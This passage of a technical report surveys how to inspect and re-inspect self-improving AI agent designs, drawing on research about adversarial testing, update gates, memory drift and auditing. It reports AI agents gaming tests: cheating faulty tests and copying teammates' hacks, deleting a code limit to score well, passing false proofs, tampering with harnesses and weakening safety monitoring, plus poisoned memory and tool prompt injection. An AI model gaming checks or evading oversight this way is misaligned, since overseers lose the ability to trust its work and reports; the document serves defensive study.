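| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Quality stayed about the same or improved. In many of the new teams, one agent had to request an action, another had to draft it and a third had to approve it.

Since the search optimized the judge's ratings, some of this improvement could have come from fooling the judge. Nöther and colleagues therefore also tested the teams against attacks with fixed goals, and used a rule instead of a judge to decide whether each attack had worked. The attacks' success rate fell from 56 to 17 percent in travel planning, from 39 to 15 percent for the personal assistant and from 47 to 25 percent in writing code. In financial articles it was already low and fell from 9 to 5 percent. This is good evidence that the teams really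 were safer, because the search had not used the rule.

The results are weaker for some other kinds of attack. Prompt injection through tools almost stopped working in travel planning, but it succeeded about as often as before in writing code. Preparing for three malicious agents instead of one lowered the personal assistant's quality from 3.4 to 1.5 and hardly changed its safety.

MaMa tests for harm caused by a compromised agent, not for objective hacking, and its adversary cannot alter the tools. The owner of the shop's memory module could still use the idea by having an adversary write customer conversations that lead the module to learn bad refund rules. The adversary probably helps because it looks for new attacks on every design instead of repeating the same checks, as a fixed checker would.

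### When the search learns to pass the check

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search that used a fixed evaluator. The search built an archive of prompts meant to make a chatbot respond unsafely, and a scoring model rated the responses. Some prompts were so unusual that they confused the scoring model as well. It rated safe responses as unsafe, and the search then favored the prompts that had caused the mistake. The researchers had more success with a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them.

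A checker can lose much of its value even if no model learns anything about it. Suppose 20 designs are faulty. Fifteen have an obvious fault that the reviewer catches 95 percent of the time, and five have a subtle one that it catches 20 percent of the time. Its recall is 76 percent. After it has removed the designs it flags, an average of 0.75 obvious and 4 subtle faults remain. If the survivors pass their faults on equally, the same reviewer's recall in the next generation is only

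(0.75 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.20) / 4.75 ≈ 32 percent

An owner who measured recall once, at the start, would not notice the drop.

An AI reviewer can still remove a lot of crude cheating. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used one in a search for the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. The score was the sum of the circles' radii, and the best known packings reach about 2.636. Without the reviewer, runs with the stronger of two models had reported scores above ten billion. Programs that the reviewer flagged could no longer be used as parents for new programs. It flagged 8 to 17 percent of the stronger model's programs, depending on the setup, and none of the weaker model's.

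However, the reviewer did not lead to better packings. The runs without it did at least as well after the researchers discarded scores above 3, which no valid packing can reach. There were only two runs of each kind, so small differences mean little. A simple limit on the score would have caught the most blatant cheating with almost no effort, leaving the reviewer to look for hacks with believable scores.

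### Checks to keep out of the loop

Whether the meta agent should see a check depends on how a component can pass it. If the runtime refuses all access to order records, the memory module can pass only by no longer using them, so the meta agent can safely see the result. Showing it the result of a test with a planted command is riskier, because the module could pass by filtering out that one command and no others. Such results are only evidence of safety, and they lose their value once the search has adapted to them. Hiding the checking code is not enough if the agent can edit what the check relies on, as agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

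*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) strictly separated review during the search from final validation. The search began with 152 ideas for making a coding agent cheaper to run and developed the selected ones separately. Reviewers in the search could send a design back for revision as often as necessary. Each design went through final validation only once, on tasks from outside the search, after the researchers had frozen it. A rejected design did not get another try, and the validation results were never fed back into the search. Four changes passed, and together they cut costs by about a third compared with the original agent. They did so even with a model that had not been used in the search, although the average score fell by about 6 percent.

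Rejecting a good design for one small fault can be too strict. The owners could instead repair it and test it again, but they would need a supply of checks that have not been used in the search. They would also have to keep the written reasons for a rejection from the meta agent, because a report that names the faulty line reveals much more than a simple "no".

### Reviewing an archive as a family tree

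An inspector rarely has to read a whole design in an archive, because most of the design's code comes from its parent. Here is an invented archive of nine memory designs for the online shop. Design A is the first, and each line leads from a parent to its children.

```
A ─┬─ B ─┬─ D ─┬─ G
   │     │     └─ H
   │     └─ E ─── I
   └─ C ─── F
```

| Design | New lines | Descendants | What changed |
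|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | First version |
| B | 60 | 5 | Saves a rating with each case |
| C | 90 | 1 | Summarizes long conversations |
| D | 80 | 2 | Deletes failed steps from the log |
| E | 50 | 1 | Prefers recent cases |
| F | 30 | 0 | Shortens the summaries |
| G | 40 | 0 | Removes duplicate rules |
| H | 70 | 0 | Copies the log before changing it |
| I | 60 | 0 | Groups cases by product |

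If every change only adds lines, the nine designs have 4,680 lines in total, which take 23.4 hours to read at 200 lines per hour. Reading A in full and then only the changes reduces this to 880 lines, or 4.4 hours.

The inspector should start with A and B, because six of the nine designs contain B's code. If the inspector finds a fault in B before the search continues, the other five never inherit it. In a running search, nobody knows yet how many descendants a design will have, but ALMA's archive counts how often the search has drawn on each design, which is a reasonable guide to what to read next.

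Suppose the inspector discovers that D deletes failed steps from the evaluator's log. G and H descend from D, so the owners should withdraw all three until someone has checked them. A test would show that G has the same fault. H no longer has it because it works on a copy of the log, so H can return. The owners should also recalculate the scores of D and G, because the evaluator computed them from logs that were missing the failed steps. Otherwise, the search would keep using D and G as parents.

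The family tree can be incomplete. ALMA's meta agent looks at up to five earlier designs before it writes a new one, so it could have copied code from design D into design I even though I descends from E. The archive should record every design the meta agent saw at each step. The owners can then find the designs written after the meta agent looked at D in the same step, and either search them for the copied lines or test them all with the test that exposed the fault.

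A dangerous change can be only a few characters long. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a long text a model may drop from its working memory. One program scored well because it dropped nothing. The search had deleted `[-k:]`, the code that limited how much the program kept. A comment marked the function containing this code as off limits, but the software did not enforce it. The researchers discarded this program, from step 1,264, and reported the one from step 1,073 instead.

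A missing limit like that is easy to see in a list of changes, but much harder to find if the meta agent has rewritten the entire file. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when models could rewrite whole files than when they could only make limited edits.

*Harmony Harness* uses an AI reviewer that reads only the change from parent to child and the meta agent's explanation for it. The reviewer does not see the logs of the failure that prompted the change, because almost any change seems justified to someone who has just seen the problem it addresses. It estimates the risk of overfitting, and the search rejects the child if the risk is too high. To test the reviewer, the researchers planted eleven kinds of overfitting in real designs, from a list of task names to a rule that happens to suit only the search tasks. They also added four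 kinds of sound change that look suspicious, so that a reviewer could not score well by rejecting everything unusual.

Since new code can conflict with old code, someone still needs to read the final design from beginning to end before anyone uses it.

### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

The meta agent copies code from earlier designs and also reads their scores and logs to learn what works. If cheating worked before, it may cheat again without copying any lines, and a search for copied code would miss it.

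In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 coding agents to test how they respond when a colleague cheats. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code for that particular test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

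When agents worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. These cheaters all wrote their own code, so a search for copied lines would have found nothing.

Rejecting the cheat did not always stop agents from cheating, because they could still learn from it how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. In another, the rate of cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

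Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

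The effect depends heavily on the model and the situation. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The habit didn't always last. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on its next problem in the same conversation, but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

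None of these experiments involved an archive of agent designs, so applying their results to one is an inference. The effect may be similar, because a meta agent also sees earlier work along with its score. But it may be weaker, because a meta agent can usually raise the score without cheating, whereas cheating was the only way to pass Vaid's problems.

The nearest real case is an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems in mathematics. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that a shared library made every successful submission visible to all the agents. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the program that checked them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, other agents found these proofs while searching the library for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.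 Some agents objected, but by then others had adopted the trick.

In the circle-packing search, the reviewer flagged 16.6 percent of programs when the agents could look up earlier attempts and 7.8 percent when they could not. With only two runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

If the inference is right, the owners should move a rejected design, with its logs and score, to a place that inspectors can read but the meta agent cannot, because marking it as rejected is not enough. Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, so this is only a precaution. Vaid also recommends calling work accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

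### What a random sample can show

An owner who cannot afford to review everything may read a random sample instead. Manufacturers have long used this method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. If a share *p* of the designs is faulty, the chance that *n* reviews find nothing is

(1 − *rp*)ⁿ

where *r* is the reviewer's recall. Suppose 300 reviews find no faults. With perfect recall, the owner can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of designs are faulty, because a higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95 percent of the time. With a recall of 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent. It rises further if the reviewer is worse at finding the faults that have survived earlier checks.

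A limit of 1 percent still allows for ten faulty designs in an archive of 1,000, and all ten could be in the top ten. A random sample describes the archive as a whole, but the owner wants to know about the few designs that the search has selected, so reviewers have to read each of those individually.

Random samples also often miss rare faults. If one design in 1,000 leaks customers' addresses, a sample of 300 has a 30 percent chance of including it, which leaves a reviewer with 80 percent recall a 24 percent chance of finding it. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 reviews, three times the number of designs.

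Sampling is useful for finding faults that have spread. If 60 designs have inherited the same fault, a random sample of 50 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. The inspector can then follow the family tree to find the others. A modest sample can therefore reveal a problem with the search itself, such as a loophole in the scoring, before the search wastes much more of its budget.

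### Grouping similar designs

Many designs in an archive are nearly the same, so a reviewer may want to inspect one from each group and approve the rest. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) found in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* that agents from the same search behave much alike. They let a meta agent see all earlier designs, only the seven starting designs, or the seven best so far. Showing it the best seven produced the highest average scores on the training questions. But those agents were also more similar to each other than the ones it wrote after seeing only the starting designs, as they tended to solve the same questions. Accurate agents look alike on this measure because they all solve most questions, but another measure showed a similar pattern.

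Agents that solve the same questions can still handle private data differently. Similar code doesn't guarantee similar performance either. *Harmony Harness* used a program to compare the code of 137 evolved harnesses. The program sorted them into 112 groups under a strict definition of a duplicate, but only 9 under a looser one. Among the harnesses that had scores, differences in code were almost unrelated to differences in performance (correlation 0.03). Some pairs that the program classified as identical performed very differently.

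Groups can still save work by helping the inspector organize the reading. After studying one harness in full, the inspector can read the others in its group much faster by looking only at the differences. Approving the others unread would be a mistake, because the program that dropped nothing from a model's memory differed from a sound one by very little text, and so did agent 114. *Harmony Harness* suggests comparing behavior instead of text, such as the sequence of tools each harness uses. An inspector could run every design on the same bait and group the designs by what they tried to read or send.

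### What 1,000 reviews cost

Published prices for AI review differ by a factor of about a thousand because the reviews differ in depth. In the table, the price for Claude Opus 5 comes from tests by Yang and colleagues, and the price for the team of agents comes from Anthropic. Going by the figures from Ishibashi and colleagues, their small reviewing model appears to have used 14,000 to 31,000 tokens per program, which costs 1 to 3 cents. The last row assumes 500 lines per design, 200 lines per hour and pay of $100 per hour.

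| Review | Cost per design | Cost for 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check by a small model | $0.01–0.03 | $14–32 |
| One review by Claude Opus 5 | $3 | $3,000 |
| Anthropic's team of agents | $15–25 | $15,000–25,000 |
| One person reading everything | $250 | $250,000 |

These prices are for ordinary code changes and short programs, so a large harness would cost more to review. Time is less of a problem for AI reviewers. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 of Anthropic's reviews take 333 hours in total, but they can run at the same time. An adversary like MaMa's costs more because 25 attacks on each of 1,000 designs require 25,000 extra runs of the agent.

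Review can cost more than the search. The circle-packing runs with the stronger model cost about $391 and produced between 338 and 742 programs, or roughly 50 cents to $1.20 per program. Reviewing a program with Anthropic's system would cost 13 to 47 times as much as creating it.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much the winning design will be used. El and colleagues calculated when a designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer than the best hand-made one. On two of their four sets of questions, this happened after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never happened. The break-even point is proportional to the fixed cost, so a review that costs as much as the search would double it to about 30,000 questions. For a support agent that handles a million conversations, $25,000 comes to 2.5 cents per conversation, but the same expense would be hard to justify for a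 laboratory experiment.

### Designs that nobody will use

Most designs in an archive are never used outside it. Some are stepping stones, mediocre designs that lead to good ones, and others have no descendants. If the owners will deploy only one design out of 1,000, inspecting the other 999 may seem wasteful.

Designs without descendants need little beyond the automatic checks that every design gets before and during its first run, because their faults can do harm only while they run in the sandbox. But an unused design may be used later. In ALMA, every design keeps some chance of being drawn until the search ends, and the owners may start another search from the same archive a year later.

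Stepping stones matter more, even though reading the winner in full covers any code it inherited from them. A stepping stone with a false score can draw the search toward an exploit and away from better designs. In the transaction task, the exploit appeared early in the winning run, and the rest of that run's budget did not raise its score. The meta agent may also learn from a stepping stone's example, if Vaid's results carry over to archives.

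Inspecting a stepping stone takes the least work just before its first use as a parent. Designs that the search never builds on then need only the automatic checks, and a fault has not yet spread to later designs. An AI review of the changes is usually enough, and each design needs it only once, however often the search reuses it. The archive should mark every other design as uninspected, and the software should block such designs from being deployed or used as parents. Otherwise, someone who later finds a high-scoring program in the archive could easily assume that somebody had read it.

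## Re-inspecting components that change after approval

A carefully inspected design can still change once it is in use. The shop's support agent saves new rules after its conversations, a programmer gives it another tool, a search rewrites part of its harness, and the model's developer releases new weights. Any of these can alter what the agent does, and most leave the approved code unchanged.

An approval has to list everything the inspector tested: the code version, the model, the permissions and the memory contents at the time. When one of these changes, the owners have to decide how much of the inspection to repeat.

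### Approving code and approving what it stores

The code of a memory design may stay the same for a year, while the database it fills changes after every conversation. An inspector can establish from the code that the shop's module keeps customers' records apart, including those it saves later. But whether the agent gives sensible refunds depends on the saved rules, most of which were saved after the inspection.

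Shah and Kathrotia recommend treating saved memories, learned rules and generated plugins as untrusted inputs and recording where each one came from. They cite research in which a few poisoned training tasks could lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turned off security checks, including on later tasks that contained nothing malicious.

The shop could hold each new rule in a separate store until a reviewer has compared it with the refund policy. Automatic checks may be enough for old cases, because a bad case that can be retrieved only in conversations with the same customer does less damage than a bad rule that enters every prompt. Shah and Kathrotia point out that tracking where memories came from mainly helps to detect problems, so the runtime must still limit what the agent can do after it reads a bad memory.

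### Update gates in three systems

An update gate is a set of checks that a change must pass before it takes effect. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes one for HarnessOpt, which improves an agent's harness between batches of tasks. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an agent that revises its own harness partway through a four-hour job to speed up a program. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a growing library of guardrail tools, which are small programs that report whether a planned action looks dangerous.

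| | HarnessOpt | BOXBOX | Guardrail tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | The end of a batch of tasks | A request from the agent, or a crash | A risk that calls for a tool |
| What may change | Harness scripts, but not skills or configuration | The whole harness | A new tool, or an old one merged with it |
| Checks | The code compiles, runs on five tasks, then goes through the full validation set | The new version loads and can take over the task | A sandboxed run, then an AI audit |
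| Human approval | First redesign only | None | None |
| After a failure | Return to the previous version | Return to the previous version | Up to three rounds of repair, then removal |

HarnessOpt first runs all the training tasks with the original harness, and a diagnostic agent searches the logs for structural problems such as missing tools. The resulting proposal covers memory, tools and control flow, and nothing changes until the user accepts it. This is a sensible point for human approval, but HarnessOpt makes later updates without asking the user.

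Updates made after a component is approved can still affect its safety. For two models that got stuck after failed tool calls, HarnessOpt added code that interrupts the loop and retries with less reasoning. This helped the models finish spreadsheet tasks. The change might also make them less careful with a risky command, but the gate measures only task performance.

Such a gate can miss the effects of a change if it tests only a few tasks. If a change makes the agent crash on 10 percent of tasks, a test on five tasks has only a 41 percent chance of showing it. Shen and colleagues usually disregard gains too small to distinguish from chance, but small losses are just as hard to detect. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, the gate rejected a change that raised the limit on an agent's turns from 12 to 18. The change had improved the score on the search tasks but lowered it on the validation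 tasks and exceeded the token budget. The budget was the more reliable reason for rejection, because there were only eight validation tasks and a single task moved that score by 12.5 points.

BOXBOX recovers from bad updates better than it detects them. A separate program, the kernel, pauses the task, saves its state and starts a review session. The reviewing agent reads the history, edits the harness and saves the change in Git, which records every version of the files. The kernel then loads the new harness and passes the task to it. The new version stays provisional until the agent next requests a review. If the new version crashes before then, the kernel restores the last confirmed version and starts a review of the failure. A version that dropped a safeguard without crashing would still be confirmed.

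The main purpose of these reviews is to find ways to work faster. They took a median of 2.1 percent of the time and 13.8 percent of the model cost, and the resulting programs were 1.70 times as fast as the originals, compared with 1.44 times when the harness stayed fixed. In a smaller test on 14 tasks, restricting the agent to predefined parts of the harness lowered the speedup from 1.58 to 1.35, so a strict list of permitted edits can reduce the speedup.

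Tan and colleagues call BOXBOX a research prototype and say that production use would require security review and human oversight before changes take effect. At the median rate of five reviews in four hours, a person might have to approve a change every 48 minutes for each running agent.

### What an audit of safety tools found

The guardrail library's gate is the only one of the three that checks for security faults. The system writes a tool for a newly recognized risk, searches the library for a similar tool, and merges the two if it finds one. It runs the result in a sandbox, and an AI auditor checks the logic and looks for ten common weaknesses, such as running commands hidden in the input or storing secrets as plain text. The auditor repairs a faulty tool and checks it again. It also audits merged tools, so approval of the old version does not carry over to the new one.

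Tools meant to protect people were often faulty themselves. In one case, a user wanted to share genetic data with a doctor, and the tool built to protect it wrote sensitive information to a log file. On average, more than 20 percent of the tools written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o were vulnerable at first, although the models had been told to avoid all ten weaknesses. The audit and repairs reduced the vulnerable share from 44.8 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.9 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o's finance tools.

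An AI that judges its own repairs could simply be satisfying itself. Yang and colleagues therefore had four security researchers examine samples from three benchmarks without seeing the AI's verdicts. Added together, the samples give these results:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools examined | 360 | 360 |
| Faulty, according to people | 86 | 26 |
| Faulty tools that the AI also flagged | 74 | 20 |
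| Sound tools that the AI flagged | 15 | 5 |

The repairs removed real faults, since people also found far fewer afterward. If the human verdicts are correct, the AI flagged 86 percent of the faulty tools before repair and 77 percent after it. The remaining faults may have been harder to find, but there were only 26 faulty tools left, so the drop could be due to chance. People found faults in 6 (1.8 percent) of the 335 repaired tools that the AI did not flag.

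The researchers looked for the same ten weaknesses as the AI, so these figures leave out other kinds of fault. A secure tool can still fail to recognize danger. In a separate test, the finished library raised GPT-4o's accuracy in telling safe from unsafe behavior from 62.7 to 78.2 percent, but the system had built the library while working through the same 252 cases. A merged tool can lose part of what either old tool did, so anyone who merges tools should also rerun the cases that each old tool handled correctly.

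### A re-inspection rule

Fu and colleagues propose treating a harness change like a code change to a safety-critical runtime. Each change would come with a contract that names the component, the failure it should fix, the expected improvement, the properties that must not change, a test that could prove the prediction wrong, and a way to undo the change. They would require human approval for changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the human review itself. They have not tested the proposal, but the contract would give an inspector a specific claim to check.

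For the shop, the rule could look like this. If a change fits several rows, all of their checks apply.

| Change | What to inspect again |
|---|---|
| New permission or data source, or any change to logging, review or rollback | Everything, by an AI reviewer and a person, before the change takes effect |
| New tool or new code with the same permissions | The difference and the code connected to it, by an AI reviewer, followed by all the tests |
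| New model weights | Behavior with the old and new weights, including all the safety tests |
| New general rule in memory | The rule, its source and the refund policy, before first use |
| 1,000 new conversations in memory | Answers to a fixed set of requests, compared with those at the last full approval |
| 20 smaller changes since the last full review | Everything, including a person reading the current version from beginning to end |

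The numbers 1,000 and 20 are starting points, which the owners should adjust to the possible harm. The last two rows catch changes that are harmless individually but add up. Each new version has to be compared with the last fully approved version, because the version just before it may already have drifted.

Making a check stricter can also cause trouble. In one of the methods that Tan and colleagues compared with BOXBOX, an automatic search added a rule requiring agents to prove a speedup before submitting their work. On one later task, the rule checked the wrong folder for the proof. It blocked 473 submissions over almost four hours, and agents could not have passed the check by fixing their evidence.

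The log should contain the contract, the exact versions and the test results. For important approvals, Fu and colleagues also want a record of who decided, what evidence they saw and which risks they knew about. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the approver missed a warning or never received it.

Returning to an old version of the code takes one command, but the rules the faulty version saved stay in the database. The owners therefore need a snapshot of the memory for every approved version. If the safety policy has become stricter since an old version was approved, they also have to test that version again before restoring it. HarnessOpt puts its larger changes behind switches, so a user can turn one off without losing later improvements. A rollback can't recover a refund the shop has already paid, so it is safer to try a change on a small share of conversations first.

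### A memory that drifts

In this invented example, the shop approves the repaired memory module after running the agent on a fixed set of 200 customer requests. The agent gave a refund outside the policy in two of them. After the approval, nobody changes the code, the model or the permissions.

Later, an annoyed customer talks the agent into an unjustified refund and gives the agent five stars. The module writes a new rule, "Settle complaints quickly and generously." The AI reviewer checks the rule against the refund policy and approves it because it does not mention refunds. More refunds bring more good ratings, and the module writes more rules like this one.

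After every 1,000 conversations, the owners run the 200 requests again with a copy of the current memory. The next four runs produce 3, 5, 8 and 12 refunds outside the policy. Each increase looks small compared with the previous run, but an alarm set at seven such refunds goes off in the third run. If the true rate were still 1 percent, that alarm would go off in only about 0.4 percent of runs.

The owners stop the module from saving anything, restore the approved snapshot and keep the drifted memory as evidence. To find the cause, they can turn off half of the new rules, repeat the run and continue with whichever half produces the refunds. If only one of 60 new rules is responsible, this takes about six rounds. The search may fail here because several similar rules have the same effect. The module also puts every rule into every prompt, so it may have learned something wrong from any conversation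 after the first bad rule was added. The simplest repair is to rebuild the memory from conversations before that point.

In this example, checking individual rules missed the drift, but repeating the requests revealed it. The repeated requests would have missed it too if the bad refunds had involved only a product the shop added after approval, so the owners should regularly add recent requests to the set and record how the approved version handles them. Repeating the requests every 1,000 conversations may also be too infrequent for an agent like the simulated one that learned its refund habit within ten rounds.

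### When the model changes

The owners cannot read a change to a model's weights as they would a change to code, so they can only examine what the new model does. They also have to re-examine the harness, because it may have relied on how the old model behaved.

Shah and Kathrotia developed harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash and then ran them unchanged with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. One harness solved 42.5 percent of 40 held-out tasks with Flash but only 30 percent with Argon. Another was supposed to stop the agent from finishing with an untested edit, but it made an exception on the last turn. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, it let through no untested edits with Flash and one with Argon. Both differences could be due to chance, but the second exposed a gap that was already in the code.

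To compare two models, an inspector gives both the same requests with the same harness and a copy of the same memory, and looks at each answer that changed, because totals can hide changes. Suppose the old model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new one refuses 982. The new model may have learned to refuse 12 requests that the old one accepted, and begun to accept 10 that it refused. The inspector should read those 10 first. Answers also vary from run to run, so the inspector should run the old model twice to see how many answers change anyway.

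A fixed list of requests reveals only the changes that somebody thought to test for. An automated auditing agent instead questions a model, forms theories about its behavior and designs further tests. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in 2025, Anthropic tried one on a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13 percent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42 percent.

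*AuditBench*, from 2026, is a broader test that uses 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, which the models do not reveal when asked. Its auditing agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, so an inspector should test the agent and its tools together. Results like these show that auditing agents are useful for finding problems, but a clean report from one is weak evidence that a new model is safe.

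### Keeping the inspector out of reach

All of these checks depend on records that the agent might be able to change. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examined the released materials of four self-improving systems and one that automates research, and found signs of tampering in all five. In the two systems with the longest runs, some early tampering remained in the final agents' ancestry for dozens of iterations. In tests on matched pairs of harmful and harmless edits, AI auditors were good at recognizing and locating tampering but worse at naming its type. Having an AI auditor check each change is therefore worthwhile, as long as the agent cannot alter the versions it compares.

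In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its own agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Shah and Kathrotia's main rule is that a changeable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. A new version must not give itself more access than its parent had. The operating system can enforce much of this by making the files read-only for the agent. A written instruction is much weaker. When an optimizer added a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change, the share of unverified finishes on 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project rose from 15 to 30 percent. That is only three more cases, but the rule clearly did not prevent unverified finishes.

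BOXBOX keeps its kernel and the scoring of the agent's work outside the editable harness, but the review session runs under the current version of that harness. If an update accidentally shortened error messages, the next reviewer might not see the errors that would reveal the problem. A safety reviewer should run in a fixed harness and read records made by software that the agent cannot edit. The shop's test requests, alarm threshold, memory snapshots and approval log should likewise be kept in an account that neither the support agent nor the meta agent can write to.

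The AI reviewer's model will change too. Before a new version takes over, the owners should test it on the planted faults that the old version caught and the ones the old version missed. A new version with a better average score may still miss a fault that the old one always caught.
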